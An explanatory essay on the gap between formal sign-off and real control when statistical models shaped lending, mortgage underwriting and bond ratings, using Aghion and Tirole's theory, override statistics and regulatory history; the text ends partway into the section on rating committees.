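# When people kept the right to decide but models made the decisions: credit, ratings, trading and insurance

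## What is the difference between the right to decide and control of the decision?

A bill that has passed both houses of the United Kingdom's Parliament becomes law only when the monarch agrees to it. This agreement, the Royal Assent, is now a formality, according to UK Parliament's glossary entry *Royal Assent*, although the monarch still has the right to refuse. The House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders* (2007) dates the last refusal to 1708, when Queen Anne rejected a bill for settling the militia in Scotland. Someone predicting what the next Act will contain therefore needs to follow only the votes in the two houses.

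In many organisations, someone senior or licensed must approve a decision before it takes effect, while the content of the decision comes from elsewhere, such as a junior colleague or a piece of software. In finance, statistical models came to shape who gets a loan, how safe a bond looks, when to buy and sell, and what an insurance policy costs. People continued to approve these decisions. How much they still decided is a question of fact, and answering it requires separate terms for the right to decide and control over the result.

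Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision or to reverse it. Real authority is effective control over the decision's content, whoever holds the right. The British monarch shares formal authority over bills but has no real authority over them. This usage follows the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. A sign-off is the step at which a named person approves a decision so that it can take effect. An override is a human decision that departs from what a model recommends. A sign-off is ceremonial when the rules still require it but it almost never changes the outcome, because the person lacks the information, time, skill or freedom to change it.

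The "because" in that last definition matters. An engineer who recalculates every load in a bridge design and then agrees with it has changed nothing either, but her sign-off is real because she would have stopped a bad design. So a low count of overrides doesn't prove that a person lacks control of the decision. Aghion and Tirole suggest such a count as one way to measure who has real authority, but they warn that a subordinate who expects to lose will stop proposing what his superior would reject. A very powerful superior may therefore have little to override.

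In *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) called activity "ceremonial" when it matters because a rule requires it, whatever its concrete effects. In their example, a doctor must treat a sick worker by accepted procedures, and whether the treatment works matters less. They argued that in organisations that depend on such rules, the formal structure becomes separated from the daily work, and inspection and evaluation become ceremonial too. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a paper on research teams that include AI systems, counts approval as substantive rather than ceremonial only if the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and has real power to override the recommendation or escalate it.

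### From Weber's officials to a theory of approval

The German sociologist Max Weber described this gap in government departments early in the twentieth century. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, he characterised bureaucratic administration as "the exercise of control on the basis of knowledge". Officials have technical training, and their years in the post give them knowledge of particular facts and access to documents that outsiders never see. The minister above them usually has neither the training nor the experience. Weber remarked that ministers and presidents hold the only offices in the modern state that require no technical qualification, and he thought the permanent official more likely than his "nominal superior" to get his way in the long run.

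Weber allowed one partial exception, the capitalist entrepreneur, who he thought stayed relatively free of control by other people's expert knowledge. The exception doesn't cover the salaried staff of a bank or an insurer, because Weber counted large private firms as bureaucracies.

Aghion and Tirole say they follow Weber in treating unequal knowledge as the key to who controls a decision. Weber's minister is ignorant because of who he is and how he got the job, whereas the superior in their model chooses how much to learn about a proposal. She weighs the time and effort of learning against how far she can trust the person proposing it. She can always reverse her subordinate, but she holds back when he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants.

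### The model step by step

There are two parties, a principal (she) and an agent (he). A board of directors and its management would fit, or a thesis adviser and a student. They face at least three possible projects and can carry out one of them or none. At the start all the projects look alike, and at least one is bad enough for each party that choosing blind would be worse than doing nothing. Events then run in this order:

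1. A contract gives the right to decide to one party. The case that matters here is the one where the principal keeps it.
2. Each party privately spends effort on learning what the projects are worth. Effort buys a probability: with luck a party learns everything, and otherwise nothing.
3. The agent tells the principal as much as he likes of what he has learned, which in practice means that he recommends his own favourite.
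4. The principal picks a project, or none.

If the principal has learned the payoffs, she picks her own favourite and the agent's advice is beside the point. If only the agent has learned them, she approves his proposal, because on average it is worth something to her and a blind choice is not. In that case he has the real authority and she has the formal authority. If neither has learned anything, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

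EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where

- B is what the principal gains from her own favourite project;
- E is the probability that she learns the payoffs herself, which also measures her effort;
- e is the probability that the agent learns them;
- α (alpha) is the congruence of their aims, the fraction of B that she can expect when the agent gets his favourite. It is above zero and at most one. In the simplest version it is the probability that both prefer the same project;
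- g(E) is the cost to her of the effort that yields E.

How much should she read, then? A little more effort brings her B in a few more cases. But in those cases she would have got eαB anyway by approving what the agent put in front of her, so the true gain from reading is only the difference. She should go on until that difference equals the cost of the next bit of effort, written g′(E):

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

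As the agent's knowledge improves and his aims get closer to hers, the left-hand side shrinks and she reads less. This account doesn't assume that anyone is lazy or in awe of an expert.

The agent chooses his effort e so that (1 − E)b = g′(e), where b is his private benefit from getting his favourite project and g is now his own cost of effort. The more his superior checks, the less he tries to find out, since she will follow her own view whenever she has one. In this theory, a superior who checks less therefore loses some control but gets a subordinate who works harder.

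The uninformed principal is completely powerless here only because of the payoffs in the model. A footnote describes a variant with a project that would harm her, in which she can refuse to sign until the agent shows her evidence that rules this project out. So a person who signs off on proposals they can't judge may still have some power, if they can insist on seeing certain papers first.

### A worked example

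Suppose that the cost of effort is g(E) = cE²/2, where c scales the cost, and that B = c = 1. The condition then becomes E = 1 − αe. This example simplifies the theory of Aghion and Tirole, who assume that the marginal cost of effort starts near zero, rises with effort, and becomes infinite as E approaches certainty. The quadratic form meets the first two assumptions but not the third. The example also holds the agent's effort constant, while the full theory lets it respond.

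| Situation | She learns for herself | She approves without knowing | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.8, e = 0.5 | 60% | 20% | 0.58 |
| α = 0.95, e = 0.95 | about 10% | 86% | 0.91 |
| She believes α = 0.95, but α = 0.5 (e = 0.95) | about 10% | 86% | 0.52 |
| She knows that α = 0.5 (e = 0.95) | about 53% | 45% | 0.61 |

In the first row, the agent is decent but often has nothing to offer, so the principal does most of the work herself. (In the remaining 20% of cases, neither of them knows anything and they do nothing.) In the second row, the agent is very good. The principal looks into about one case in ten, approves the great majority unread, and is much better off than in the first row. Her sign-off is close to ceremonial by the definition above, and it is also the right policy. Calling a sign-off ceremonial is therefore not a criticism, and showing that someone signed without reading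 does not show that the decisions were bad.

The third row is the dangerous one because the principal's trust is misplaced, yet she puts in the same effort and approves the same share of cases unread as in the second. She expects 0.91 and gets 0.52. Had she known, she would have checked about half the cases and got 0.61. The loss from a wrong belief grows with the square of the error, so small mistakes hardly matter. If the true α were 0.90 instead of 0.95, her misjudgement would lower her result by about 0.001.

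In practice, a large error might not last, because the principal could learn from experience. The theory leaves this out because it covers only a single decision. With α at 0.5, about half of the proposals she looks into would differ from her own choice, and she would soon notice if she kept a tally. The third row describes a lasting state only if nobody keeps a tally, or if the agent used to deserve the trust and conditions have since changed.

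Another variant looks more like an ordinary sign-off. In the version above, the principal and the agent investigate at the same time. If the principal starts only after the agent makes a proposal, her condition becomes (1 − α)B = g′(E), which doesn't depend on the agent's effort. With α = 0.8, she then looks into 20% of proposals, compared with 60% before, because she no longer needs to investigate in case he finds nothing. Waiting has its own risk. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors and the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually can't do anything but accept if they first get involved when the documents arrive.

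*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) tested a version of the model in a laboratory, with money at stake. Behavior changed in the predicted directions, but not by the predicted amounts. Principals gave the agent the right to decide only about 40% of the time when doing so would have raised their own expected earnings. Whoever held the right spent more on learning than self-interest justified, and this did not fade with repetition. Between 30 and 50% of those without the right made no effort, depending on the treatment, though a little effort cost almost nothing. Much of this behavior is consistent with a dislike of being overruled and of regretting a choice afterwards.

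That result fits poorly with the idea that approval becomes a formality on its own. People who hold a right to decide seem to like using it. When they face a single decision and a clear price for learning about it, they read too much. If approvers in real offices read too little, their working conditions are probably the reason.

### What moves control to the subordinate

Aghion and Tirole list six such conditions, all of which leave the formal right where it was.

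- Overload. A superior with many subordinates has one stock of attention to divide among them. In the worked example a single agent with α = 0.8 and e = 0.5 gets her full attention 60% of the time; ten such agents get it 6% of the time each. The authors conclude that the best-run organisation is always somewhat overloaded, because a busy superior can credibly promise not to interfere. A promise to play golf would be better still, they add in a footnote, if anyone could believe it.
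- Urgency. When a product will soon be obsolete, each day of checking costs sales. The shorter the horizon, the more cursory the look, and if α is high enough she approves without looking.
- Performance measurement. If a firm can measure results and pay the agent for them, he brings more proposals and she has less reason to check them. The paper cites General Electric in the 1980s, where head office left the mature businesses to budgets and bonuses and involved itself closely in aircraft engines and medical equipment.
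- Several superiors. Each of n equal partners gets only 1/n of the benefit of checking, and so leaves it to the others. With quadratic costs the total amount of checking falls. With costs that rise very steeply the extra pairs of eyes can win out.
- Reputation. A superior may want her staff to know that she steps in only over important things. The authors keep this apart from rubber-stamping, since here she knows better and lets the matter pass.
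- Lenient rules. These appear in the paper's summary without a section of their own. The nearest thing in the body is an arrangement in which the agent goes ahead without permission and the superior can stop him only afterwards, at a cost, so that she does it only when the stakes are high.

Several of these recur in the financial cases, overload and urgency above all.

### Where a statistical model differs from a subordinate

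The theory is about two people, and putting a credit score or a pricing formula in the agent's place strains it.

A statistical model does not choose its effort. Its builders and data determine its e, which does not rise when its user stops checking. The agent's condition therefore drops out, and with it the compensation for lost control. Overload made some sense in Aghion and Tirole's firm because it increased subordinates' initiative, but it has no such effect on a scoring formula.

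Congruence also changes meaning. A formula has no private benefit or career, so α must stand for the match between what the formula predicts and what the organisation wants. This match can weaken when the world changes, without any visible change in the output. Aghion and Tirole treat α as given, but for a statistical model somebody has to estimate it, which is why the third row of the table deserves more attention here than in a theory of bosses and staff.

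The organisation also chose the model, and Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) rebuilt the theory around this fact in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. The firm is the principal, the AI system looks for the firm's preferred project without effort, and the human employee is an agent with aims of his own. The person who signs may therefore be further from the organisation's goals than the software is. The theory also predicts that the employee will investigate less as the system gets better or, in the paper's words, that people "fall asleep at the wheel". Under the paper's simplest cost function, if the system's choices are worth 80% as much to the employee as his own favourites, an employee with the final say investigates 60% of the time when the system finds the firm's preferred project half the time, and 28% of the time when it finds that project 90% of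 the time.

A better system can therefore leave the firm worse off. In the same simple version, when the employee has the final say, the firm gains from having a system only if the system's success rate exceeds α, the employee's congruence with the firm. This version assumes that an employee working alone always finds out what he needs to know, so the threshold is probably too strict, and the direction of the result is more believable than the exact number.

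Aghion and Tirole's principal also bears the loss when she approves a bad project, whereas a salaried approver bears only part of it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, modelled a worker who can do a task by hand, pass it to an AI system and check the result, or pass it on unchecked. The worker weighs his own reward and penalty, the institution has larger ones, and neither is biased. Their illustrative figures give the worker a 75% chance of success and the system 65%. If the task takes 2.5 units of effort by hand and the worker is poor at spotting the system's errors, he nets 2.0 by doing it himself and 3.1 by passing it on unchecked. He sensibly passes it on, and the institution's payoff from him drops from 6.75 to 4.9. In this model a worker delegates either everything or nothing, so a small difference in how well he can check may switch him from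 one to the other. This route to unread approval is worse than the one in the worked example, because the signer may approve unchecked work even when the system doesn't deserve his trust and he doesn't believe it does.

Choosing a model doesn't always give an organisation full control of it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, points out that a firm that buys a commercial language model picks the vendor and writes the instructions, but can't change the values the vendor trained into it. In his tests on an open model, the version with that training was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it. He concludes that such a system can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off, and that some of the control then lies outside the firm. His evidence concerns language models whose vendors control the training, and he leaves out systems that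 a firm trains and runs itself. A lender that buys its scores from an outside company is in a similar but less extreme position.

Loan officers, bond-rating committees, traders, insurance underwriters and insurers' doctors all kept the right to decide after models began making the decisions, but some lost more control than others.

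## What did lenders' staff still decide once credit scores arrived?

Underwriting means deciding whether to accept a loan or an insurance risk, and on what terms. Until about 1990, people did this by hand for American mortgages, according to Foote, Loewenstein and Willen in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*. They checked each application against fixed limits, such as maximum ratios of the loan to the value of the house and of monthly debt payments to income. Applications that met every limit were easy to decide, but if one failed a limit, the underwriter had to judge whether, say, a long record of prompt payment made up for a heavy debt burden. The developers of an early computer system, quoted in the paper, called this judgment an art that one generation of underwriters taught the next.

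Such an underwriter had formal authority and, in borderline cases, much of the real authority too. But mortgage defaults are rare, so a single underwriter would see too few in a career to learn how far a good payment record offsets the risk of a small down payment.

Lenders of smaller sums had a statistical alternative much earlier. The engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded a company in California in 1956 and sold their first commercial scorecards in 1958. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012), a history of these scorecards, describes a factory-like process. The firm collected samples of old accounts from a lender's credit office, hired housewives to process the data, and delivered a card made for that lender. The FICO score, introduced in 1989, instead uses the files of a credit bureau, which collects payment records from many lenders. A lender can therefore buy the score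 without any past accounts of its own.

### How a scorecard works

Here is a small invented scorecard.

| Attribute | Points |
|---|---|
| Time at current address | under 2 years: 20; 2 to 5 years: 30; over 5 years: 45 |
| Late payments in the past two years | none: 80; one: 50; more: 15 |
| Age of credit file | under 3 years: 25; 3 to 10 years: 45; over 10 years: 60 |
| Recent applications for credit | 0 or 1: 50; 2 or 3: 35; more: 10 |

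Ann has lived at her address for six years, paid late once, has a twelve-year-old credit file and has recently applied for credit five times. She gets 45 + 50 + 60 + 10 = 165 points. Ben has been at his address for three years, has never paid late, has a five-year-old file and has applied once. He gets 30 + 80 + 45 + 50 = 205. The cutoff is the lowest score at which the recommendation is to lend. If it is 200, the recommendation is to lend to Ben but not to Ann.

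The points come from data on the lender's past customers. An answer earns more points if it was more common among people who repaid than among people who didn't. Suppose a score of 200 corresponds to 20 good payers for every bad one, and every additional 20 points double those odds. If the lender earns $100 on a good loan and loses $2,000 on a bad one, it breaks even at odds of 20 to 1, so the cutoff is 200.

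A loan officer can still override the scorecard. She makes a high-side override if she refuses Ben, who passed, because he lost his job yesterday, and a low-side override if she lends to Ann, who failed, because Ann keeps large savings at the bank. At Ann's 165 points, the odds of repayment are only about 6 to 1, and the lender expects to lose about $200 on each such loan. The officer's extra information has to more than triple those odds before the lender can expect a profit. Savings that Ann pledges as security might do that, but a good impression of her probably wouldn't.

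Someone also has to keep the cutoff up to date, because the risk that a given score represents can change. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks, gave an example in its guidance for examiners, *Credit Scoring Models* (Bulletin 1997-24). A score of 200 at first meant 60 good accounts for each bad one and later only 30, although higher scores were still safer than lower ones. If the odds halved for the invented lender too, its break-even score would rise from 200 to 220. A loan officer who sees one applicant at a time could hardly notice this, especially as new loans can take 18 to 24 months to show their quality. Managers can see it in reports on the whole portfolio, and the OCC described moving the cutoff as their easiest remedy. Scoring therefore let whoever set the cutoff choose how much risk to take, and left loan officers to decide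 the exceptions.

### Counting the exceptions

The OCC classified overrides by the reason for them. A policy override follows a special rule set by management for certain applications. An informational override relies on a fact that the scorecard leaves out, such as large deposits. An intuitive override relies on a "gut feeling", in the OCC's words. Counting these together in one override rate overstates the staff's freedom, since an officer who makes a policy override is still following management's rules.

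Override rates need careful reading because scorecard vendors agreed on what an override was but calculated the rates differently. The OCC calculated the high-side rate by dividing refusals above the cutoff by all applicants above it, and the low-side rate by dividing approvals below the cutoff by all applicants below it. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants pass and officers refuse 30 of them, while 400 fail and officers accept 40. The high-side rate is then 5% and the low-side rate is 10%.

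Some banks also used a band instead of a single cutoff. They sent applicants with scores from 190 to 210, for example, to an analyst and left them out of the override figures. The OCC thought this inappropriate and wanted banks to treat 210 as the cutoff, so that every approval within the band counted as a low-side override. A bank whose analysts followed its policy could therefore have almost no overrides by its own count but many by the OCC's.

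### How discretion became suspect

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, as amended, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the Act, classifies methods of deciding on credit as either "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" or "judgmental". Any method that fails to meet the first standard counts as judgmental, whether it is a loan officer's opinion or a badly built scorecard.

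A sound scorecard gave lenders only a small direct legal advantage. It could award points for age, provided that it didn't treat applicants aged 62 or over less favourably. A lender relying on judgment could consider age only case by case, to assess something else about the applicant. *What's The Score On Credit Scoring*, BankersOnline's February 1996 advice to bankers, pointed out that a scorecard that ignored age didn't need to meet the statistical standard.

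A larger advantage of following the score came from the way examiners looked for discrimination. The OCC reasoned that if a bank lends on the score alone, two applicants with different scores are not in the same position, and the bank may treat them differently. Once the bank allows overrides, an examiner can compare a white applicant whom an officer approved below the cutoff with a black applicant with a similar score whom the bank refused, and ask what distinguished them. An officer who followed the score created no such pair. The OCC told banks that its examiners "will focus particularly on overrides".

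The scorecard itself could still be unlawful if one of its variables put a protected group at a disadvantage without a business need. But the OCC said it would accept a variable that had a statistical link to repayment and an understandable connection with creditworthiness. Lenders could meet this standard more easily than they could explain hundreds of individual exceptions. Poon's history of the period describes credit scoring as an aid to oversight and administrative law.

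The suspicion of overrides had some basis. In the San Francisco Fed's essay collection *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003), the researcher Dan Immergluck cited the case of Deposit Guaranty, a lender whose overrides had favoured non-minority applicants. He also warned that a lender could keep its override count low by leaving exceptions to mortgage brokers.

The OCC's 1997 bulletin listed "excessive overrides" among the bad practices its examiners had seen, and said that too many overrides defeated the purpose of having a model. Wayne Rushton, the official who signed it, said in an interview for American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* that frequent overrides were also a fair-lending concern, because they make it less likely that a bank applies the same criteria to everyone. He accepted that a bank might override more often while trying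 to expand one kind of lending, if it did so evenhandedly.

The bulletin didn't say how many overrides were too many. It told banks to set their own maximum, and it allowed for differences between products and for a period of adjustment after a bank introduced scoring. Bankers nevertheless believed that examiners used a specific figure. A reader of the trade newsletter Compliance Action (1999) asked about a rule that examiners would look for discrimination once overrides passed 10%. The newsletter replied that this was "the word on the street", at least for the OCC, but that the written examination procedures didn't contain it. It advised banks to start an audit at 5% or even less, and to watch for the loan officer "who believes that he or she knows better than the system". The exchange is good evidence of the advice that banks were getting, though only thin evidence of what examiners did.

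The newsletter also proposed a test of the officers. A disproportionate number of bad loans that officers had approved despite scores below the cutoff would show that the scoring system worked and the officers' judgment was poor. This test is unfair because applicants below the cutoff default more often than others, so even a skilful officer's low-side overrides will be overrepresented among the bad loans. Her overrides should be judged against the default rate for applicants with the same scores. The test also can't assess high-side overrides, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers have since run experiments on whether lenders' overrides help.

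The opposite risk briefly drew attention early in 1996, when news came out that Toys "R" Us had turned down Lawrence Lindsey, a governor of the Federal Reserve, for its credit card. The store used an automatic system, which apparently rejected him because of the number of recent inquiries into his credit. Kevin Stein of the California Reinvestment Committee, another contributor to the San Francisco Fed's collection, recalled that the trade press expected lenders to look harder at such cases and named this the "Larry Rule". He wondered whether the refusal of a poor or immigrant applicant had ever led to the same soul-searching.

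### A bank with two scores

A rare set of loan files from 1996 gives some idea of how far one bank's decisions differed from its scores. In *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores, and Judgmental Review*, Collins, Harvey and Nigro examined 2,266 applications for unsecured home-improvement loans that a large regional lender received that year in one metropolitan area. The lender used a credit bureau's score together with a custom scorecard of ten attributes. The researchers compared refusal rates for applicants above and below the area's median income. They then calculated what would have happened under other methods, keeping the overall refusal rate at the actual 41.7%.

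| Method | Gap in refusal rates (lower-income minus higher-income, percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The bank's actual decisions | 23.5 |
| Bureau score alone, cutoff 651 | 11.4 |
| Custom score alone, cutoff 191 | 30.8 |
| Fitted "judgmental" model | 13.0 |
| The custom card's ten attributes, with new weights | 24.7 |
| Seven of those attributes, with new weights | 14.4 |

Collins and colleagues conclude that judgmental underwriting produces a smaller gap than custom scoring. Their table doesn't quite show that, because their "judgmental" underwriter is a regression too. It predicts the bank's approvals from the bureau score, the number of major and minor blemishes on the credit record, and whether the applicant was already a customer. The comparison shows how much the gap depends on the choice of attributes. Collins and colleagues got the last row by dropping income, the highest credit limit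 and inquiries from finance companies, three attributes that someone at the bank or its vendor had chosen to include.

People were involved only in the first row's decisions. The bank's actual gap was about seven points narrower than the custom score alone would have produced. The bureau score may explain part of that difference, but the data can't separate its effect from the staff's. The bank also refused about 23% of the 444 applicants with custom scores between 195 and 210, all of whom would have passed at a cutoff of 191, with almost no difference between the income groups. That is far above the bankers' 10%, although some of these applicants presumably failed on the bureau score. The researchers couldn't obtain repayment records, so nobody can say whether the bank's departures from the custom score were good lending.

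### How two buyers came to write the rules for mortgages

Many American lenders sell their mortgages soon after making them, and the largest buyers are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to support the mortgage market. In the 1980s, underwriters had to follow the two companies' published guidelines but had discretion within them. In the 1990s, the companies put their guidelines into software.

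The mortgage industry's first attempts at automation copied human underwriters. Countrywide, a large lender, introduced a system in 1993 that imitated its experts' decisions. By 1995, according to Foote and colleagues, the industry seriously doubted the accuracy of such systems, whose designers hadn't asked whether the experts' reasoning was sound. Freddie Mac instead studied records of which loans had gone bad. It found that the down payment and credit score predicted default well, while the ratio of debt payments to income, which underwriters had treated as a basic limit, added little. Foote and colleagues' explanation is that borrowers typically default when they lose a job or fall ill while the house is worth less than the loan, and a low ratio at the start is little protection against losing one's whole income.

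On a one-page worksheet from Freddie Mac, a loan met the company's standard if its "risk units" added up to no more than 15. Foote and colleagues tried the worksheet on some invented loans. A borrower with a 10% down payment, a credit score above 790 and debt payments of more than half her income got 14 units and passed. Another had the same down payment and debt payments of less than a third of his income, but a credit score of 640. He got 17 and failed. An underwriter who applied the traditional limit on debt payments, about 36% of income, would probably have ranked them the other way round.

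Freddie Mac also compared the worksheet with human underwriters after finding that about 1,000 loans it had bought from one lender seemed to fall outside its guidelines. Staff scored 700 of them on the worksheet in a few hours, while underwriters spent six months reviewing all 1,000. Each method passed about half the loans, but often not the same ones. Over the next three years, the loans that failed on the worksheet went into foreclosure almost three times as often as those that passed. The loans the underwriters rejected performed about the same as those they approved.

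The result is striking, but Freddie Mac ran the comparison and had developed the worksheet itself. The lender's own staff had approved every one of these loans before selling them, so they had probably already rejected the worst applications that people can recognise. The reviewers also read files without meeting the borrowers. Still, the comparison shows that a second human reading of approved files added very little, and a sign-off usually involves much the same kind of reading.

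Freddie Mac released its software, Loan Prospector, in 1995, and Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter at about the same time. A loan officer typed in the details of the borrower and the loan, and the software returned a rating. "Accept" meant that Freddie Mac would buy the loan without further analysis. "Caution", or "refer" for government-backed loans, meant that a person had to underwrite the loan by hand before it could qualify.

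The lender's risk depended on whether the software had accepted the loan or an underwriter had approved it after a "caution". A lender that sells a mortgage makes promises about it, known as representations and warranties, and may have to buy the loan back if they prove false. After an "accept", the buyer's own software had assessed the borrower. The rules allowed an underwriter to approve a loan after a "caution", but her employer was then vouching for her judgement, she had more work to do, and the buyer might be reluctant to take the loan. She could also refuse a borrower whom the software had accepted, but the lender then gave up a loan it could easily sell. Fannie Mae has since extended the protection it gives lenders that use its software, Desktop Underwriter. WBK's *Fannie Mae Announces Updates to Selling Guide*, a law firm's notice of changes from November 2025, reports that these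 lenders get relief when certain debts that the borrower hadn't disclosed come to light after closing.

The software spread well beyond the loans the two companies bought. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, found in trade journals that some lenders ran every application through one of the systems and underwrote by hand only what it didn't accept. Other investors and lenders had long used the two companies' guidelines as a benchmark, so an "accept" was useful even for a loan the lender meant to keep. But the new rules were secret, so a lender had to use the software to find out whether a loan met them. The two systems handled less than a quarter of eligible loans in the first half of 1997 and just over 60% by 2001. In 2023, lenders used them to underwrite around two-thirds of all new American mortgages.

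Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found a way to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the computers. Loan Prospector used new statistical rules from the start, whereas the early Desktop Underwriter mostly automated Fannie Mae's existing manual guidelines. Lenders generally picked the system of the company that already bought most of their loans. The researchers therefore compared early users of the two systems from 1992 to 1996, matching loans by ZIP code, year, borrower income group and type of buyer.

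After lenders adopted Loan Prospector, the share of their loans that exceeded 2.5 times the borrower's income rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 22%. The effect was close to zero for loans that other rules still constrained, such as government-backed loans and those sold to Fannie Mae. In a separate comparison with similar lenders that had neither system, automation shortened the time from application to closing by only about four days.

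Two points on a base of 22% is a small difference, but it suggests that the lenders' own underwriters had little real authority over these loans. If they had kept it, replacing one buyer's software with the other's should have made little difference. Instead, similar borrowers in the same ZIP code got different amounts of credit because their lenders usually sold to different companies. The Desktop Underwriter lenders in the comparison were also constrained, since they were applying Fannie Mae's older rules. The software mainly removed the discretion that people had used in applying such rules.

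Shared rules also had effects that no single underwriter could have produced, because a change to a shared system reaches all its users at once. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan estimate that house prices rose by an extra 1.8% over three years where the early Loan Prospector lenders had a market share one standard deviation higher. House prices in different counties also moved together more closely when their lenders relied on the same system.

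Foote and colleagues agree that the new systems loosened the limits on debt relative to income, but in their data the change mainly helped people with low current incomes and good prospects, especially young graduates, who bought homes sooner. They attribute the housing boom of the 2000s to a general belief that prices would keep rising. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that borrowing grew across the whole income range, and that Foote and colleagues assumed lenders adopted the software at once, when adoption took years. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's comparison is the better evidence on what the new rules did in the mid-1990s. But it stops in 1996, so their suggestion that the software contributed to the early stages of the national boom is an extrapolation.

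### Was the score ever the decision?

In the San Francisco Fed's collection, Stanley Longhofer, an economist at Wichita State University, argued that "override" is a misnomer in mortgage lending. Underwriters, he wrote, have always sorted applications into Yes, No and Maybe, and the Maybes have always needed a person. Software sorts faster and more consistently, but it leaves the Maybes undecided, so an underwriter who approves one isn't overriding anything. He thought the word was apt for credit cards, where the score is often the only thing a lender considers.

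He is right about what a "caution" meant. Counting every approval after a caution as a departure from the model would exaggerate the underwriters' independence, just as the OCC's treatment of score bands did. But he doesn't say who decides how large the Maybe group is. Foote and colleagues report that, among the loans in Freddie Mac's comparison, the 1995 version of Loan Prospector rated about 45% "accept" and the 2000 version more than 87%. Human underwriters had approved 52% of the loans, and those loans had a higher delinquency rate than the larger group the 2000 version accepted. So in five years Freddie Mac cut the share of loans that needed human review from more than half to about an eighth, without taking away anyone's right to decide.

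Longhofer also admitted that lenders might be too reluctant to approve applicants whom the model hadn't accepted, because the review took effort and buyers might not want the loans. Stein said more harshly that second reviews could seem "more theoretical than real". Neither offered figures. In the same collection, Fifth Third, a bank in Ohio, described a more serious arrangement in which a committee met every week to review every refused mortgage application from a minority applicant. The bank didn't say how many refusals it reversed.

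### Current practice

German banks still leave their staff considerable room to decide, according to the people who work there. For *Crediting Humans*, a 2025 FAccT conference paper, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The study covers consumer loans of up to about a million euros. The bank's software combines its own data on the customer with an outside credit score, usually from the credit bureau Schufa, and shows the adviser a green, yellow or red light. Green means that the adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means that the application should fail. Yellow sends the case to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the software.

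Staff can also bypass the system. One interviewee described parents on parental leave who wanted a home loan, which an employee arranged by hand. Another described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The money would easily last until then, but the software recorded only that he had no income. These are sound reasons for a low-side override, since the officer knows something the form has no field for. The same freedom also works against customers. An adviser recalled colleagues refusing a business customer because the bank had once had a default in the same sector.

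Züger and colleagues take such accounts as evidence that human control in this market is still extensive. The interviews show that staff have ways to bypass the software and that banks approve of them. But the researchers didn't measure how often staff depart from a green or red light, and bank employees have reasons to describe their own judgement as important. Some staff who worked closely with the software called it AI and overestimated it, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules set by management.

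The two big US mortgage buyers have dropped their best-known cutoff. Since 16 November 2025, Fannie Mae has not required a minimum credit score of 620 for new loans that go through Desktop Underwriter, and Freddie Mac made a similar change earlier that year, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025). The change did not return the decision to loan officers, because the software now determines eligibility from its own analysis of risk factors, whatever the score, according to Orrick's *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025). Lenders must still order the scores. A borrower with a score of 610, who would once have been ineligible under a published rule, is now assessed by a calculation that neither she nor her loan officer can see.

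Lenders also have more choice of scoring model now, but people well above the loan officer make that choice. *Pulte targets FICO 'monopolies' while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that 37% of applications in Desktop Underwriter in September 2026 included a score from VantageScore, FICO's main competitor. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates the two buyers, wants a newer FICO model in full use by September 2028, according to *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026).

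Banks can still count their high-side and low-side overrides, but the OCC has withdrawn the bulletin that told them how. On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of banks' models. They also rescinded the bulletin, numbered 1997-24, as the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes an FDIC release saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The guidance doesn't apply to generative AI or AI agents, according to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

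## Who decided which securities were rated AAA, the committee or the model?

American bank examiners treated a loan officer's departures from the score as a warning sign. Bond-rating agencies, by contrast, assured investors that people had final authority over their models.

A bond rating is a letter grade for the risk that a borrower will fail to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch grade bonds from AAA down to D, which means the bond is already in default, and grades of BBB- and above count as investment grade. Moody's, the third large agency, calls its top grade Aaa. Its benchmark for that grade was an expected loss of less than 0.0016% over five years, or less than $16 on a $1 million bond, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's preliminary staff report, *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010). Investors used to pay for ratings, but since the 1970s the issuer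 of a bond has chosen and paid the agencies that rate it.

At Moody's, the lead analyst on a deal presented the calculations and the legal analysis to a committee of other analysts and managers, who discussed them and voted. The committee therefore had the formal authority, and it could publish a rating that differed from what Moody's called the "modeled rating". Fitch told investors in 2006 that its ratings came from a formal committee process and were "not simply model output", according to Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*

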